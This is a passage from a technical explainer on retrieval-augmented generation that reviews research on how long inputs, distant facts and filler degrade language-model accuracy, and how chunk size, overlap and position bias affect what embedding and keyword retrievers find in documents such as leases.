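| Llama-3.1-8B, variable sums | 100 | 92 | 83 | 96 | 37 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 99.1 | 92.2 | 89.0 | 87.8 | 82.4 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 97.0 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 100 | 99.0 | 89.2 | 57.3 | 37.2 | 9.7 |
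| Mistral-7B, variable sums | 100 | 98 | 99 | 68 | 24 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 95.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 | 70.6 | 43.4 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 97.4 | 97.7 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 33.8 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 81.5 | 96.3 | 91.0 | 34.8 | 17.1 | 0.0 |

At 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy in answering was 24.2 points lower. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so the model lost more than 60% of its margin over guessing. Most of that loss had occurred by 7,500 tokens.

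The recitation scores do not fully support the claim of "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title. A model that can copy the evidence when told to may still have failed to use it in the run where it had to answer. The recitation prompt ended with the heading "Problem Description", which also appeared above the evidence, so the model could match the heading and copy the text that followed. In the MMLU answering run, the model had to output only an option number, so it could not copy the evidence first. The variable sums also require more than recitation, because the model has to pick three values and ignore 47 others of the same form.

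GSM8K is probably the closest of the four to the property manager's question, because the evidence already contains most of the reasoning. Llama's score on it fell only 5.4 points at 7,500 tokens, but Mistral's fell 27.2.

### Blank space, masked filler and adjacent evidence

Du and colleagues then changed the filler to find out what caused the losses. They replaced the essays with blank space, which has no content to mislead the model. In another version, they masked the filler, so that the model could not attend to it at all. They also put the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question. The table shows how many points Llama lost at 7,500 and 30,000 tokens:

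| Task | Essays in between | Blank space in between | Masked filler in between | Blank space first, evidence next to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 59 / 85 | 8 / 48 | 35 / 50 | 8 / 20 |
| GSM8K | 5.4 / 12.3 | 4.7 / 7.0 | 3.3 / 19.6 | 5.6 / 7.1 |
| MMLU | 21.4 / 24.2 | 15.9 / 20.2 | 15.9 / 21.1 | 12.1 / 19.4 |
| HumanEval | 20.1 / 47.6 | 12.2 / 31.7 | 22.0 / 50.0 | 7.9 / 18.3 |

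The losses with blank space show that misleading content was not the only cause. But blank tokens still draw some of the model's attention, so attention dilution could explain those losses. Masking rules out dilution because masked tokens receive no attention, but it leaves the evidence thousands of positions away from the question. Putting the evidence next to the question removes that distance but lets the blank tokens draw attention again.

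Du and colleagues conclude that input length itself is harmful. But none of their versions removed both distance and dilution, so their results also fit a narrower explanation, in which each of these does harm. Placing masked filler before the evidence would have removed both. The two models use RoPE, which encodes only relative distance, so the models' calculations in that version should be almost the same as in the short prompt. If so, length does its damage through distance, dilution or both, and a system designer can reduce each of them.

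Masked filler sometimes hurt performance more than blank space did. A prompt with a gap of 30,000 positions is unlike ordinary training text, so the unusual set-up may cause some of that loss. Du and colleagues relate their results to earlier work that attributed poor performance to a bias in the positions models learn from during training.

In one of their examples of such a failure, the prompt stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. A question about x3 came after 25,000 blank spaces. The model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but then concluded that it could not work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

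### Uneven results from larger models

Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models with blank space between the evidence and the question. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every variable sum right at every length. The other usable results, as changes in percentage points, were:

| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 82.4 | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
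| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 87.8 | −7.0 | −8.5 | −7.0 |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 68.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0, MMLU | 81.9 | −3.0 | −3.5 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0, GSM8K | 83.2 | +7.7 | +8.6 | +6.2 |
| Gemini 2.0, HumanEval | 86.0 | −11.0 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| Claude, GSM8K | 95.3 | −3.8 | −5.2 | −6.0 |
| Claude, MMLU | 82.2 | −41.7 | −38.8 | −67.6 |

With the same kind of filler, GPT-4o lost at most 2.1 points on MMLU, while Llama lost up to 20.2. Gemini improved on GSM8K, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that length alone hurts performance. Gemini's 11-point drop on HumanEval at 7,500 tokens, followed by a near recovery, may be partly chance, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and Du and colleagues ran each experiment once.

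Claude's MMLU accuracy at 30,000 tokens works out to 14.6%, well below chance. It must often have given no valid option, perhaps because it declined to answer or ignored the required format. The preprint also gives identical figures for Claude on variable sums and HumanEval, almost certainly by mistake, so the table above omits both rows. It calls the model Claude 3.5 in its table and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its text. The Claude results are therefore poor evidence about how length affects reasoning.

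### Losses within 3,000 tokens

Older models had trouble even with inputs shorter than the property manager's 4,000 tokens. For *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote 300 true-or-false questions that each require two facts. For example, Ethan Washington is in John's living room according to one paragraph, the room has a marble floor according to another, and the question is whether Ethan is in a marble-floored room. The two paragraphs total about 250 tokens, and Levy and colleagues added irrelevant text to make inputs of up to 3,000 tokens.

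The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing scores 50% on these questions, so the margin over guessing fell from 42 points to 18.

In one version, the added text was only copies of the two key paragraphs. The models had no irrelevant text to search through, but accuracy still fell for all of them. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 lost less accuracy than they did with irrelevant text. Most models were more accurate when the two key paragraphs were adjacent than when other text separated them.

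In most models, filler from books did more harm than paragraphs from other questions in the test, although Levy and colleagues had expected it to be easier to ignore. But they had excluded any paragraph that mentioned the same people or rooms, so the similar filler could not contradict the facts. Retrieved passages may not be filtered this way. A search for a warehouse's lease may also return a café's lease, whose terms could conflict with the warehouse's.

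As the text grew, some models replied that they lacked information, although the prompt asked for "True" or "False", and some increasingly favoured "False". Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved most models by about the same amount at every length, so accuracy still fell as texts got longer. Only GPT-4 benefited more from it in longer texts, while Gemini Pro did worse with it there. In long texts, models more often gave the answer before the reasoning or left a key fact out of the reasoning. Each of these more than tripled the odds of a wrong answer.

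### Newer models check their work less

Current reasoning models do much better, but irrelevant text still affects them. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad maths problems and before the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each problem was complete and came at the end of the prompt, as in Du and colleagues' version with the evidence next to the question. These are accuracy percentages and the average number of reasoning tokens, without and with the plays:

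| Model | Maths accuracy | Maths reasoning tokens | Science accuracy | Science reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 → 80.3 | 23,090 → 19,879 | 89.6 → 89.6 | 12,927 → 10,922 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | 29,615 → 23,380 | 81.6 → 78.0 | 11,121 → 7,619 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | 9,240 → 6,252 | 84.1 → 82.6 | 3,638 → 2,047 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | 28,771 → 16,415 | 85.1 → 82.1 | 12,364 → 6,939 |
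| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | 24,180 → 11,876 | 78.3 → 57.6 | 10,762 → 3,711 |

Nine of the ten accuracy scores fell, most by less than 7 points. A maths score based on 400 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, so Gemini's small loss could be chance. gpt-oss-120b lost 20.7 points in science, which is too large a drop to be chance.

All five models wrote less reasoning when the plays were included. Rodionov and colleagues read samples of the reasoning and found no sign that the text had confused the models, which noted that it was irrelevant and moved on. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning before the first candidate answer was 12.4% shorter than usual, while the reasoning after it, where the model checks that answer, was 36.1% shorter.

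To test whether the filler caused this directly, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model write them again after different amounts of filler. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no filler, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. The preceding reasoning was the same each time, so the filler must have made the model stop sooner.

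Reading off a notice period needs little checking. In further tests of Gemma and gpt-oss-120b on 30 problems, performance fell mainly on the medium and hard ones. For the property manager, a question that combines the notice period with a break date and an unpaid rent review is therefore a greater concern than "how many days' notice?" Rodionov and colleagues found that special prompts and extra training did little to make models more robust.

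### Copying the evidence into a new prompt

Du and colleagues address this problem by shortening the input. They first ask the model to copy out the relevant text, then start a new prompt that contains only this copy and the question. Asking for a step-by-step answer helped little in Levy and colleagues' tests, possibly because the whole input stays in the prompt while the model reasons.

Reciting first raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 43.4% to 66.7% with 7,500 tokens of essays as filler, and from 35.5% to 66.7% with 26,250 tokens. Accuracy also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% without any filler, so several points of the gain probably come from something other than the shorter input.

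GPT-4o had less to gain. Du and colleagues tested it on two sets of questions from *RULER*, which surround the relevant documents with unrelated ones. The second set includes questions that need two documents, such as what type of film both "500 Years Later" and "Manson" are. Its accuracy was:

| Questions and method | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, direct answer | 90.4 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 87.8 |
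| First set, evidence recited first | 92.2 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 88.6 |
| Second set, direct answer | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 68.4 |
| Second set, evidence recited first | 73.2 | 74.0 | 72.8 | 72.4 |

The largest gain was 4 points. Most of the others are small enough that each could be due to chance, but reciting first did better in all eight comparisons, which makes a real benefit more likely.

The method fails when the first step copies the wrong text. Du and colleagues left out *RULER* results for open models because those models' retrieval failures pushed accuracy below that of a direct answer. In the lease example, if the first step copies only the café's sixty-day clause, the second prompt lacks the text needed to correct the error. Asking for every clause that might apply, along with the address of each property, would reduce that risk but make the second prompt slightly longer.

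*Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with nearly perfect scores on standard retrieval tests failed some other basic ones. Prompts that guided the models through enough reasoning steps largely solved the problem. Asking a model to write out steps designed for the task may therefore help more than just asking it to think step by step.

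### Questions that need several facts

The property manager might also ask which of the firm's ten warehouse leases require ninety days' notice. If the model finds each clause 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will find all ten only 74% of the time. A model that seems reliable on single facts can therefore still give an incomplete list about one time in four.

*RULER* has several tasks of this kind. Some ask for all the values stored under one name or for the values under several names. Others require the model to follow a chain such as X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, or to find the most common words in a list. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on 13 tasks, with 500 examples of each task at every length, and averaged the scores. They defined a model's effective length as the longest input on which its average exceeds 85.6%, the score of Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. Some of the results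 were:

| Model | Claimed window | Effective length | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | over 128,000 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 95.2 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 32,000 | 95.5 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 87.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 16,000 | 93.6 | 91.2 | 87.2 | 75.4 |
| DBRX | 32,000 | 8,000 | 95.1 | 93.8 | 83.6 | 63.1 |
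| LWM 7B | 1 million | under 4,000 | 82.3 | 78.4 | 73.7 | 69.1 |

Every model claimed a window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half were still above the *RULER* threshold at that length. The threshold is arbitrary. Under NoLiMa's rule, a model must keep 85% of its own starting score. If the score at 4,000 tokens is used as the start, LWM would have an effective length of 16,000 tokens, because its score starts low and declines slowly. Passing under either rule doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since a model that just passes the *RULER* threshold still gets about one answer in seven wrong.

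Scores at 4,000 tokens are high partly because Hsieh and colleagues chose tasks that most models could do reasonably well at that length, so that they could see how performance changed in longer texts. They warn against concluding that models are perfect at 4,000 tokens, and acknowledge that they could not check whether tasks such as following chains of variables predict performance on real documents.

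Yi-34B, an open model tested with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, was about 15 points less accurate when asked for eight values instead of one. When several values shared a name, it often repeated some and left out others. In a list of leases, for example, these errors are hard to notice because every entry may be correct.

### How far apart the facts are

In *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether the spacing between facts matters as well as their number. In one task, a long table always contained ten people from a given country, and the model had to list them all. The inputs were about 32,000 tokens long by GPT-2's tokenizer, and somewhat longer for some of the models tested.

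Tian and colleagues first kept the ten rows together and moved the whole block from the start of the table to the end. GPT-4o mini found at least 96% of the rows wherever the block was, and Gemini 1.5 Flash at least 99.5%. They then spread the rows out in equal steps. By their formula, the smallest gap between neighbouring rows was about 240 tokens and the largest about 3,600. These are the percentages of rows that the models found:

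| Model | Rows adjacent | About 240 tokens apart | About 3,600 tokens apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0 | 39.0 | 42.5 |

For every model except Gemini, the smallest gap, 240 tokens, caused most of the drop in scores. That is only slightly longer than one of the property manager's 200-token pieces. Making the gap fifteen times wider lowered those models' scores by at most another 8 points, and sometimes raised them.

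Tian and colleagues could not explain the effect. One possibility is that when all ten rows are together, the model can find one and keep copying until the country changes, but when other rows come in between, it has to find each row separately. If so, the sharp drop would come mainly from having to make ten selections instead of copying one block, and distance itself would matter much less.

Larger models were much better at finding the block in any position, but in the Qwen family, size did less to reduce the effect of spacing. Each score comes from only about 20 tables, so small differences between columns mean little. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B also did much worse when the request came only after the table than when it came before or in both places. A RAG system could reasonably state the request both before and after the retrieved text when a question asks for a complete list.

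All of these models are from 2024. Banerjee and colleagues tested newer models on news articles, but their scores measure the retriever and the model together, so we can't tell from them how many facts a model missed in the text it received.

### Scores on much longer inputs

AI companies often advertise that their models can handle hundreds of thousands of tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a context window of 1 million tokens, 250 times the length of the property manager's prompt, but a large window does not guarantee accuracy.

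Agentpedia, a third-party site, relays scores from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same family. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so Mythos scores are also evidence about Fable. These scores are from GraphWalks, a test that fills the prompt with a long list of links between coded points. One task is to find the points that link directly to a given point, and a harder one is to follow links outward over several steps. Scores run from 0 to 100, with penalties for both missing and wrong points.

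On the multi-step task, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with 1 million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On the direct-link task, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 with 1 million tokens, so at that length it was much better at looking up links than at following them through several steps. Du and colleagues found a similar gap between reciting and answering in much smaller models.

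These scores have little bearing on a prompt of 4,000 tokens. A drop between 256,000 and 1 million tokens does not imply any loss at that length. A high score is only mildly reassuring, because the codes in the question match those in the list exactly, whereas a lease may use different words from the manager's question. Tests at 3,000 to 32,000 tokens are more relevant to RAG prompts, but none of those described here included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. A firm considering one of these models could take fifty of its own leases, ask for dates as well as clauses, and compare the answers from full prompts with the answers from the right clause alone.

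## How chunk size changes what the retriever finds

Whether the retriever finds the ninety-day clause depends partly on how the firm cut its leases before anyone asked a question.

### How a chunk gets its score

Most embedding models are transformers. The model computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in the chunk, then reduces these to a single vector for the whole chunk. This reduction is called pooling. Some models average all the token vectors, while others keep only the vector of a special token at the start or of the last token. For comparing this vector with the question's, Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the usual formula, cosine similarity:

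similarity = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

Here q and c are the vectors of the question and the chunk, and |q| and |c| are their lengths. The numerator is the dot product that Karpukhin and colleagues used. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on the vectors' directions, so vectors that point the same way score 1 and vectors at right angles score 0.

Keyword search needs no embedding model. As Li and Zhu (2026) describe in *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain*, the software lists the chunks that contain each word. The standard scoring formula, BM25, then scores each chunk by adding up the weights of the question's words it contains. Rare words have higher weights; in simplified form, a word found in n of N chunks has the weight ln(N/n). Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and chunks that are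 longer than average have their scores reduced.

### A large chunk dilutes the clause

Suppose the question has the vector (1, 0) and the notice clause, 20 tokens long, has exactly the same one. Every other sentence in the lease has the vector (0.6, 0.8), which gives it a similarity of 0.6 because it is also about a lease. If the model averages the token vectors, the chunk that contains the clause scores as follows:

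| Chunk length (tokens) | Clause's share of the chunk | Chunk's vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 100 | 20% | (0.68, 0.64) | 0.73 |
| 200 | 10% | (0.64, 0.72) | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 2% | (0.608, 0.784) | 0.61 |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | (0.602, 0.796) | 0.60 |

Suppose the store also holds a general guide to ending leases, which scores 0.65 at any chunk size because all of it is on the subject. The lease outranks the guide when the chunks are 200 tokens long, but not when they are 1,000.

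Real embedding models mix information between tokens before pooling, so they do not follow this arithmetic exactly. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in a Single Vector*, measure the actual loss with an index:

dilution = (best chunk's score − whole document's score) / (best chunk's score − average chunk's score)

A value of 0 means that the document's vector is as close to the question as its best chunk. A value of 1 means that it is no closer than the average chunk, as with the 1,000-token text in the example if its chunks are 200 tokens long.

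In one test by Lyu and colleagues, the retriever had to find the document that contained a needle. With one vector per document, an embedding model based on the language model Dream ranked the right document first in only 8% of searches at 32,000 tokens. Embedding each document in separate chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens and averaging the chunk vectors raised the success rate at that length to above 64%. Each document was still represented by a single averaged vector, so averaging cannot be the main cause of the original failure, and processing the whole text at once must do further damage.

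Dilution also affects documents of ordinary length. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten embedding models in ten languages, with questions that each depend on one short span of one document. It scored the rankings by nDCG@10, which, when only one document is right, gives 100 if that document ranks first, 50 if it ranks third and 0 if it ranks below tenth. On average, bge-m3 scored 57.2 when the right document had up to 512 tokens and 29.7 when it had between 1,536 and 2,048. The larger Qwen3-Embedding-4B fell from 71.6 to 51.0. For documents longer than 1,536 tokens, a model's place on the standard embedding leaderboard poorly predicted its score.

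### A small chunk loses the name

A 200-token chunk from page six of the lease may contain the clause but not the words "Harbour Street". Suppose the store has 100,000 chunks, and five of the question's words occur in them this often:

| Word | Chunks that contain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| tenant | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| Street | 10,000 | 2.3 |
| notice | 5,000 | 3.0 |
| warehouse | 1,000 | 4.6 |
| Harbour | 50 | 7.6 |

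The chunk with the clause matches only "tenant" and "notice", for a score of 4.6. The first page of the lease, which names the tenant and the property but has no notice period, scores 16.1. If 500 leases contain the same standard clause, their chunks all tie at 4.6, and a random twenty of them would have a 4% chance of including the right one. Adding the title "Warehouse, Harbour Street" to the chunk would raise its score to 19.1, if the weights stayed the same.

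Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, tested this remedy against more elaborate ones. They used web pages from a collection called CoRE and Wikipedia articles from one called KILT, with three small embedding models. Most of the methods used chunks of 512 tokens. These are the percentages for recall at 100, with a million documents in each collection:

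| Method | CoRE: Gemma | CoRE: Qwen | CoRE: Snowflake | KILT: Gemma | KILT: Qwen | KILT: Snowflake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chunks | 57.1 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 92.9 |
| Chunks that end with a sentence | 56.0 | 55.8 | 55.3 | 94.9 | 94.0 | 93.2 |
| Document title added to each chunk | 57.3 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 95.0 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Document summary added to each chunk | 55.6 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 94.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
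| Cut where the subject changes | 48.0 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 93.5 | 93.1 | 91.4 |
| Embed the whole document, then cut | 50.5 | 48.0 | 48.4 | 94.0 | 88.8 | 89.1 |

Adding titles changed recall by less than 1.5 points in either direction, though titles and summaries helped more often when Caspari and colleagues scored the order of the top ten results. These figures may understate how much a title would help the property manager, because the researchers counted a search as successful if it returned any chunk of the right document. A search that found the first page of the lease but missed the clause would still have counted as a success.

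The size of the collection affected recall more than the chunking method did. With plain chunks and the Gemma model, recall on CoRE fell from 82.7% to 57.1% as the collection grew from 10,000 documents to a million.

The elaborate methods also took more money or time. The most expensive one uses a language model to write a note for each chunk explaining its place in the document. Caspari and colleagues put the price at $9.60 to $14.73 for 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and its recall was within about 1.3 points of plain chunking wherever they tested it. Śmigielski and colleagues found that fixed-size chunking took less than a second per dataset and put a relevant chunk in the top five for 87.7% of questions on average. The best method that finished on every dataset reached 89.4% but took up to 12 minutes. A method that uses a language model to choose where to cut exceeded their 48-hour limit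 on seven of the eleven datasets.

### Recall at different chunk sizes

In *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval*, Bhat, Rudat and colleagues (2025) cut the documents of six question-answering datasets into chunks of 64 to 1,024 tokens, without overlap, and searched them with two embedding models, Stella and Snowflake. Recall at 1 usually rose with chunk size. With Snowflake, recall on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, rose from 15.0% at 64 tokens to 47.7% at 1,024. On SQuAD, whose answers average only four tokens, it fell from 60.9% to 42.9%.

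But recall at 1 favours large chunks, which simply hold more text. Bhat and colleagues also published recall at 2 to 5, which allows a comparison at an equal token budget, of one chunk of 1,024 tokens with two of 512 and four of 256:

| Dataset | Average answer (tokens) | Stella: 1 × 1,024 | 2 × 512 | 4 × 256 | Snowflake: 1 × 1,024 | 2 × 512 | 4 × 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 4 | 38.6 | 65.2 | 82.4 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 80.3 |
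| NewsQA | 5 | 52.0 | 78.7 | 86.8 | 66.7 | 77.2 | 80.1 |
| Natural Questions | 7 | 34.9 | 55.4 | 68.4 | 47.7 | 58.2 | 63.3 |
| COVID-QA | 11 | 30.8 | 55.8 | 70.9 | 54.2 | 57.4 | 77.1 |
| NarrativeQA | 13 | 10.7 | 13.6 | 17.0 | 10.4 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| TechQA | 47 | 61.9 | 74.8 | 67.2 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 68.0 |

For the same amount of text, four small chunks contained the answer more often than one large chunk in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was TechQA with Snowflake, and on TechQA both models did best with two medium chunks. Small chunks help because each one's vector is less diluted by unrelated text, and because the retriever can select text from four places instead of one.

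The effect of chunk size also depends on the embedding model. In Bhat and colleagues' results, going from 512 to 1,024 tokens lowered Stella's recall at 1 on four datasets and raised Snowflake's on five, even though they write that Stella benefits more from large chunks. They built four of their datasets by joining shorter texts into long documents, so a large chunk could span several texts. Dilution may be milder in a real lease, which stays on one subject.

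### Narrow questions and broad ones

A question about a notice period matches one sentence, so other sentences in the chunk move the chunk's vector away from the question's. A question about how a lease divides the duty to repair between landlord and tenant matches a whole section rather than any single sentence. For that question, a larger chunk has a vector closer to the question's and keeps the parts of the answer together.

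Stepanyan and McDermott (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency*, tested chunks of 64 to 2,048 tokens on 250 medical queries and found that the best size depended on the type of query. A language model judged which of two retrieved chunks was more helpful. Chunks of 128 tokens did best on exam questions, which depend on single facts, and larger chunks did steadily worse. For scientific queries, many of them titles of research articles, results kept improving up to 2,048 tokens. Averaging over mixed questions can hide these strong, opposite effects. Across all queries, chunk size made almost no difference, with win rates between 48.4% and 51.6%.

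The judge compared one chunk against one chunk, so the larger chunk had the advantage of containing more text. This makes the preference for small chunks on exam questions more convincing and the preference for large ones on scientific queries less so. Small chunks slow the search because the index holds more vectors. Stepanyan and McDermott could run only about a tenth as many searches per second with 128-token chunks as with 2,048-token ones.

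No chunk size worked well on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and films. The best setup in the table found only 17% of the answers. Bhat and colleagues explain that the answers often lie far from the text that resembles the question.

### Answers lost in the cutting

Dividing a document into chunks can split an answer. If the cuts fall at random, an answer of L tokens has a (c − L + 1) / c chance of staying whole in chunks of c tokens. In 64-token chunks, a four-token answer stays whole 95% of the time, but a 47-token answer, the TechQA average, does so only 28% of the time. In 256-token chunks, the 47-token answer stays whole 82% of the time. This probably explains much of why the two retrievers found at most 15% of the TechQA answers in their top five 64-token chunks. Bhat and colleagues checked for answers by matching strings, so the retrievers could not find an answer that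 no chunk contained whole.

Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counted such losses directly, using 500 SQuAD questions and chunks without overlap:

| Chunk size (tokens) | Answers lost before any search |
|---|---|
| 80 | 23 |
| 100 | 14 |
| 120 | 9 |
| 140 | 3 |

With 80-token chunks, 4.6% of the questions had become unanswerable before the retriever ran. Part of this loss occurred because Muthyam's software discarded any fragment shorter than 20 tokens, such as the last line of a paragraph, and a system that keeps these fragments would avoid it.

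Overlapping the chunks prevents the remaining failures. If each chunk repeats the last 50 tokens of the one before it, every answer of up to 51 tokens is whole in at least one chunk. With 200-token chunks, this requires storing a third more chunks. Ending each chunk at the end of a sentence also keeps a one-sentence clause intact. Neither method adds the words "Harbour Street" from page one to a later chunk.

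### Position matters before the reader sees anything

An embedding model can give more weight to some parts of a chunk than others, just as a reader can with parts of a prompt. For *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens into one document, in every possible order, and compared the document's vector with each article's own vector. With three English articles and the model jina-v3, the average similarity was 0.79 for the first article, 0.51 for the second and 0.46 for the third. mGTE had a smaller gap in English, from 0.75 to 0.64, but a much larger one in German, from 0.94 to 0.43.

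The model mGTE takes its document vector from the start token. Schuhmacher and colleagues found that this token attended more to the first 128 tokens of text than to any later block of that size. When they forced it to attend equally to every block, the articles' similarities became much more even. They did not test whether this improves search results.

Other researchers have measured the effect on search. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that moving the same evidence sentence later in a document lowered its score in every embedding model tested. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) compares several kinds of retriever on web passages of 500 to 1,024 words, with questions about the beginning, middle or end. The nDCG@10 scores include:

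| Retriever | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| bge-m3 | 88.6 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 88.1 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 94.7 |

Keyword search ignores word order, so it doesn't favor the beginning of a passage. The reranker, which reads the question and the passage together, performed almost as evenly across positions. But it can only help with passages that the first search has already found, so it can't recover a clause that the embedding model ranks 500th. Running a keyword search alongside the embedding search would be a better safeguard. BM25's high scores are probably inflated, though, because a language model wrote the questions from the passages and may have reused their words.

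Training data explains much of this bias. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models on questions whose answers were always at the beginning, middle or end of a document. Every model came to favour the position it had trained on. Training with answers spread evenly reduced sensitivity to position by 56 to 87%. In MS MARCO, a dataset widely used to train retrievers, answers are concentrated near the start.

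Zeng and colleagues found that the bias toward the start of a document grows with the document's length. When a firm embeds a whole lease, the rest of the text dilutes a clause on page six, and the model also gives more weight to page one. If the firm splits the lease into 200-token chunks, the clause is never far from the start of its chunk.

### Searching small pieces and reading large ones

Small-to-big retrieval makes the size searched and the size read two separate choices. With sections of 800 tokens and a budget of 4,000, it could work like this:

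1. Cut each document into sections of 800 tokens and each section into four pieces of 200. Embed only the pieces, and record which section each came from.
2. Score every piece against the question and sort the pieces by score.
3. Take the highest-scoring piece and look up its section.
4. Add that section to the prompt, unless an earlier piece has already brought it in.
5. Move to the next piece, and stop when the five sections that fit are in the prompt.

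Without step 4, if two pieces from the same section matched well, the same 800 tokens would appear in the prompt twice. The ranking depends only on the small pieces, so the larger sections do not dilute the match. LongRAG similarly ranks a long unit of text by its best-matching piece.

The text around a match is useful only if the reader needs it. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiChunk*, therefore add a whole section only when several of its pieces match. Their algorithm goes down the ranked list of pieces and replaces the pieces of a section with the full section when three conditions hold: at least two of its pieces are already in the prompt, the section fits in the remaining budget, and the pieces have a combined length of at least

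(section length / 3) × (1 + tokens used so far / token budget).

For a 900-token section, the threshold starts at 300 tokens, so two 200-token pieces are enough. Once half of the budget is used, the threshold is 450 tokens, and the section needs three pieces. Highly ranked pieces therefore bring in the surrounding text more easily than lower-ranked ones.

Lu and colleagues compared three methods at the same budget of 4,096 tokens. The first cut documents into plain pieces of 200. The second used a trained model to find the section boundaries and then cut within them, and the third added the merging rule. They measured the percentage of the evidence that each method retrieved:

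| Questions | Evidence per question (words) | Plain pieces | Pieces within sections | With merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GutenQA | 39 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| OHRBench | 39 | 67.1 | 68.6 | 68.3 |
| Qasper | 239 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| HiCBench, one section | 562 | 74.1 | 77.7 | 81.0 |
| HiCBench, several sections | 561 | 73.0 | 78.1 | 80.7 |

Merging raised recall by about 3 points when the evidence filled much of a section, and by almost nothing when it was a sentence or two. Lu and colleagues built HiCBench themselves to reward good chunking, so the gains on it are probably near the upper end of what a firm could expect. The small differences on GutenQA are a better guide for the property manager's one-sentence clause. The larger section could still help the reader by supplying a definition or exception that the clause depends on.

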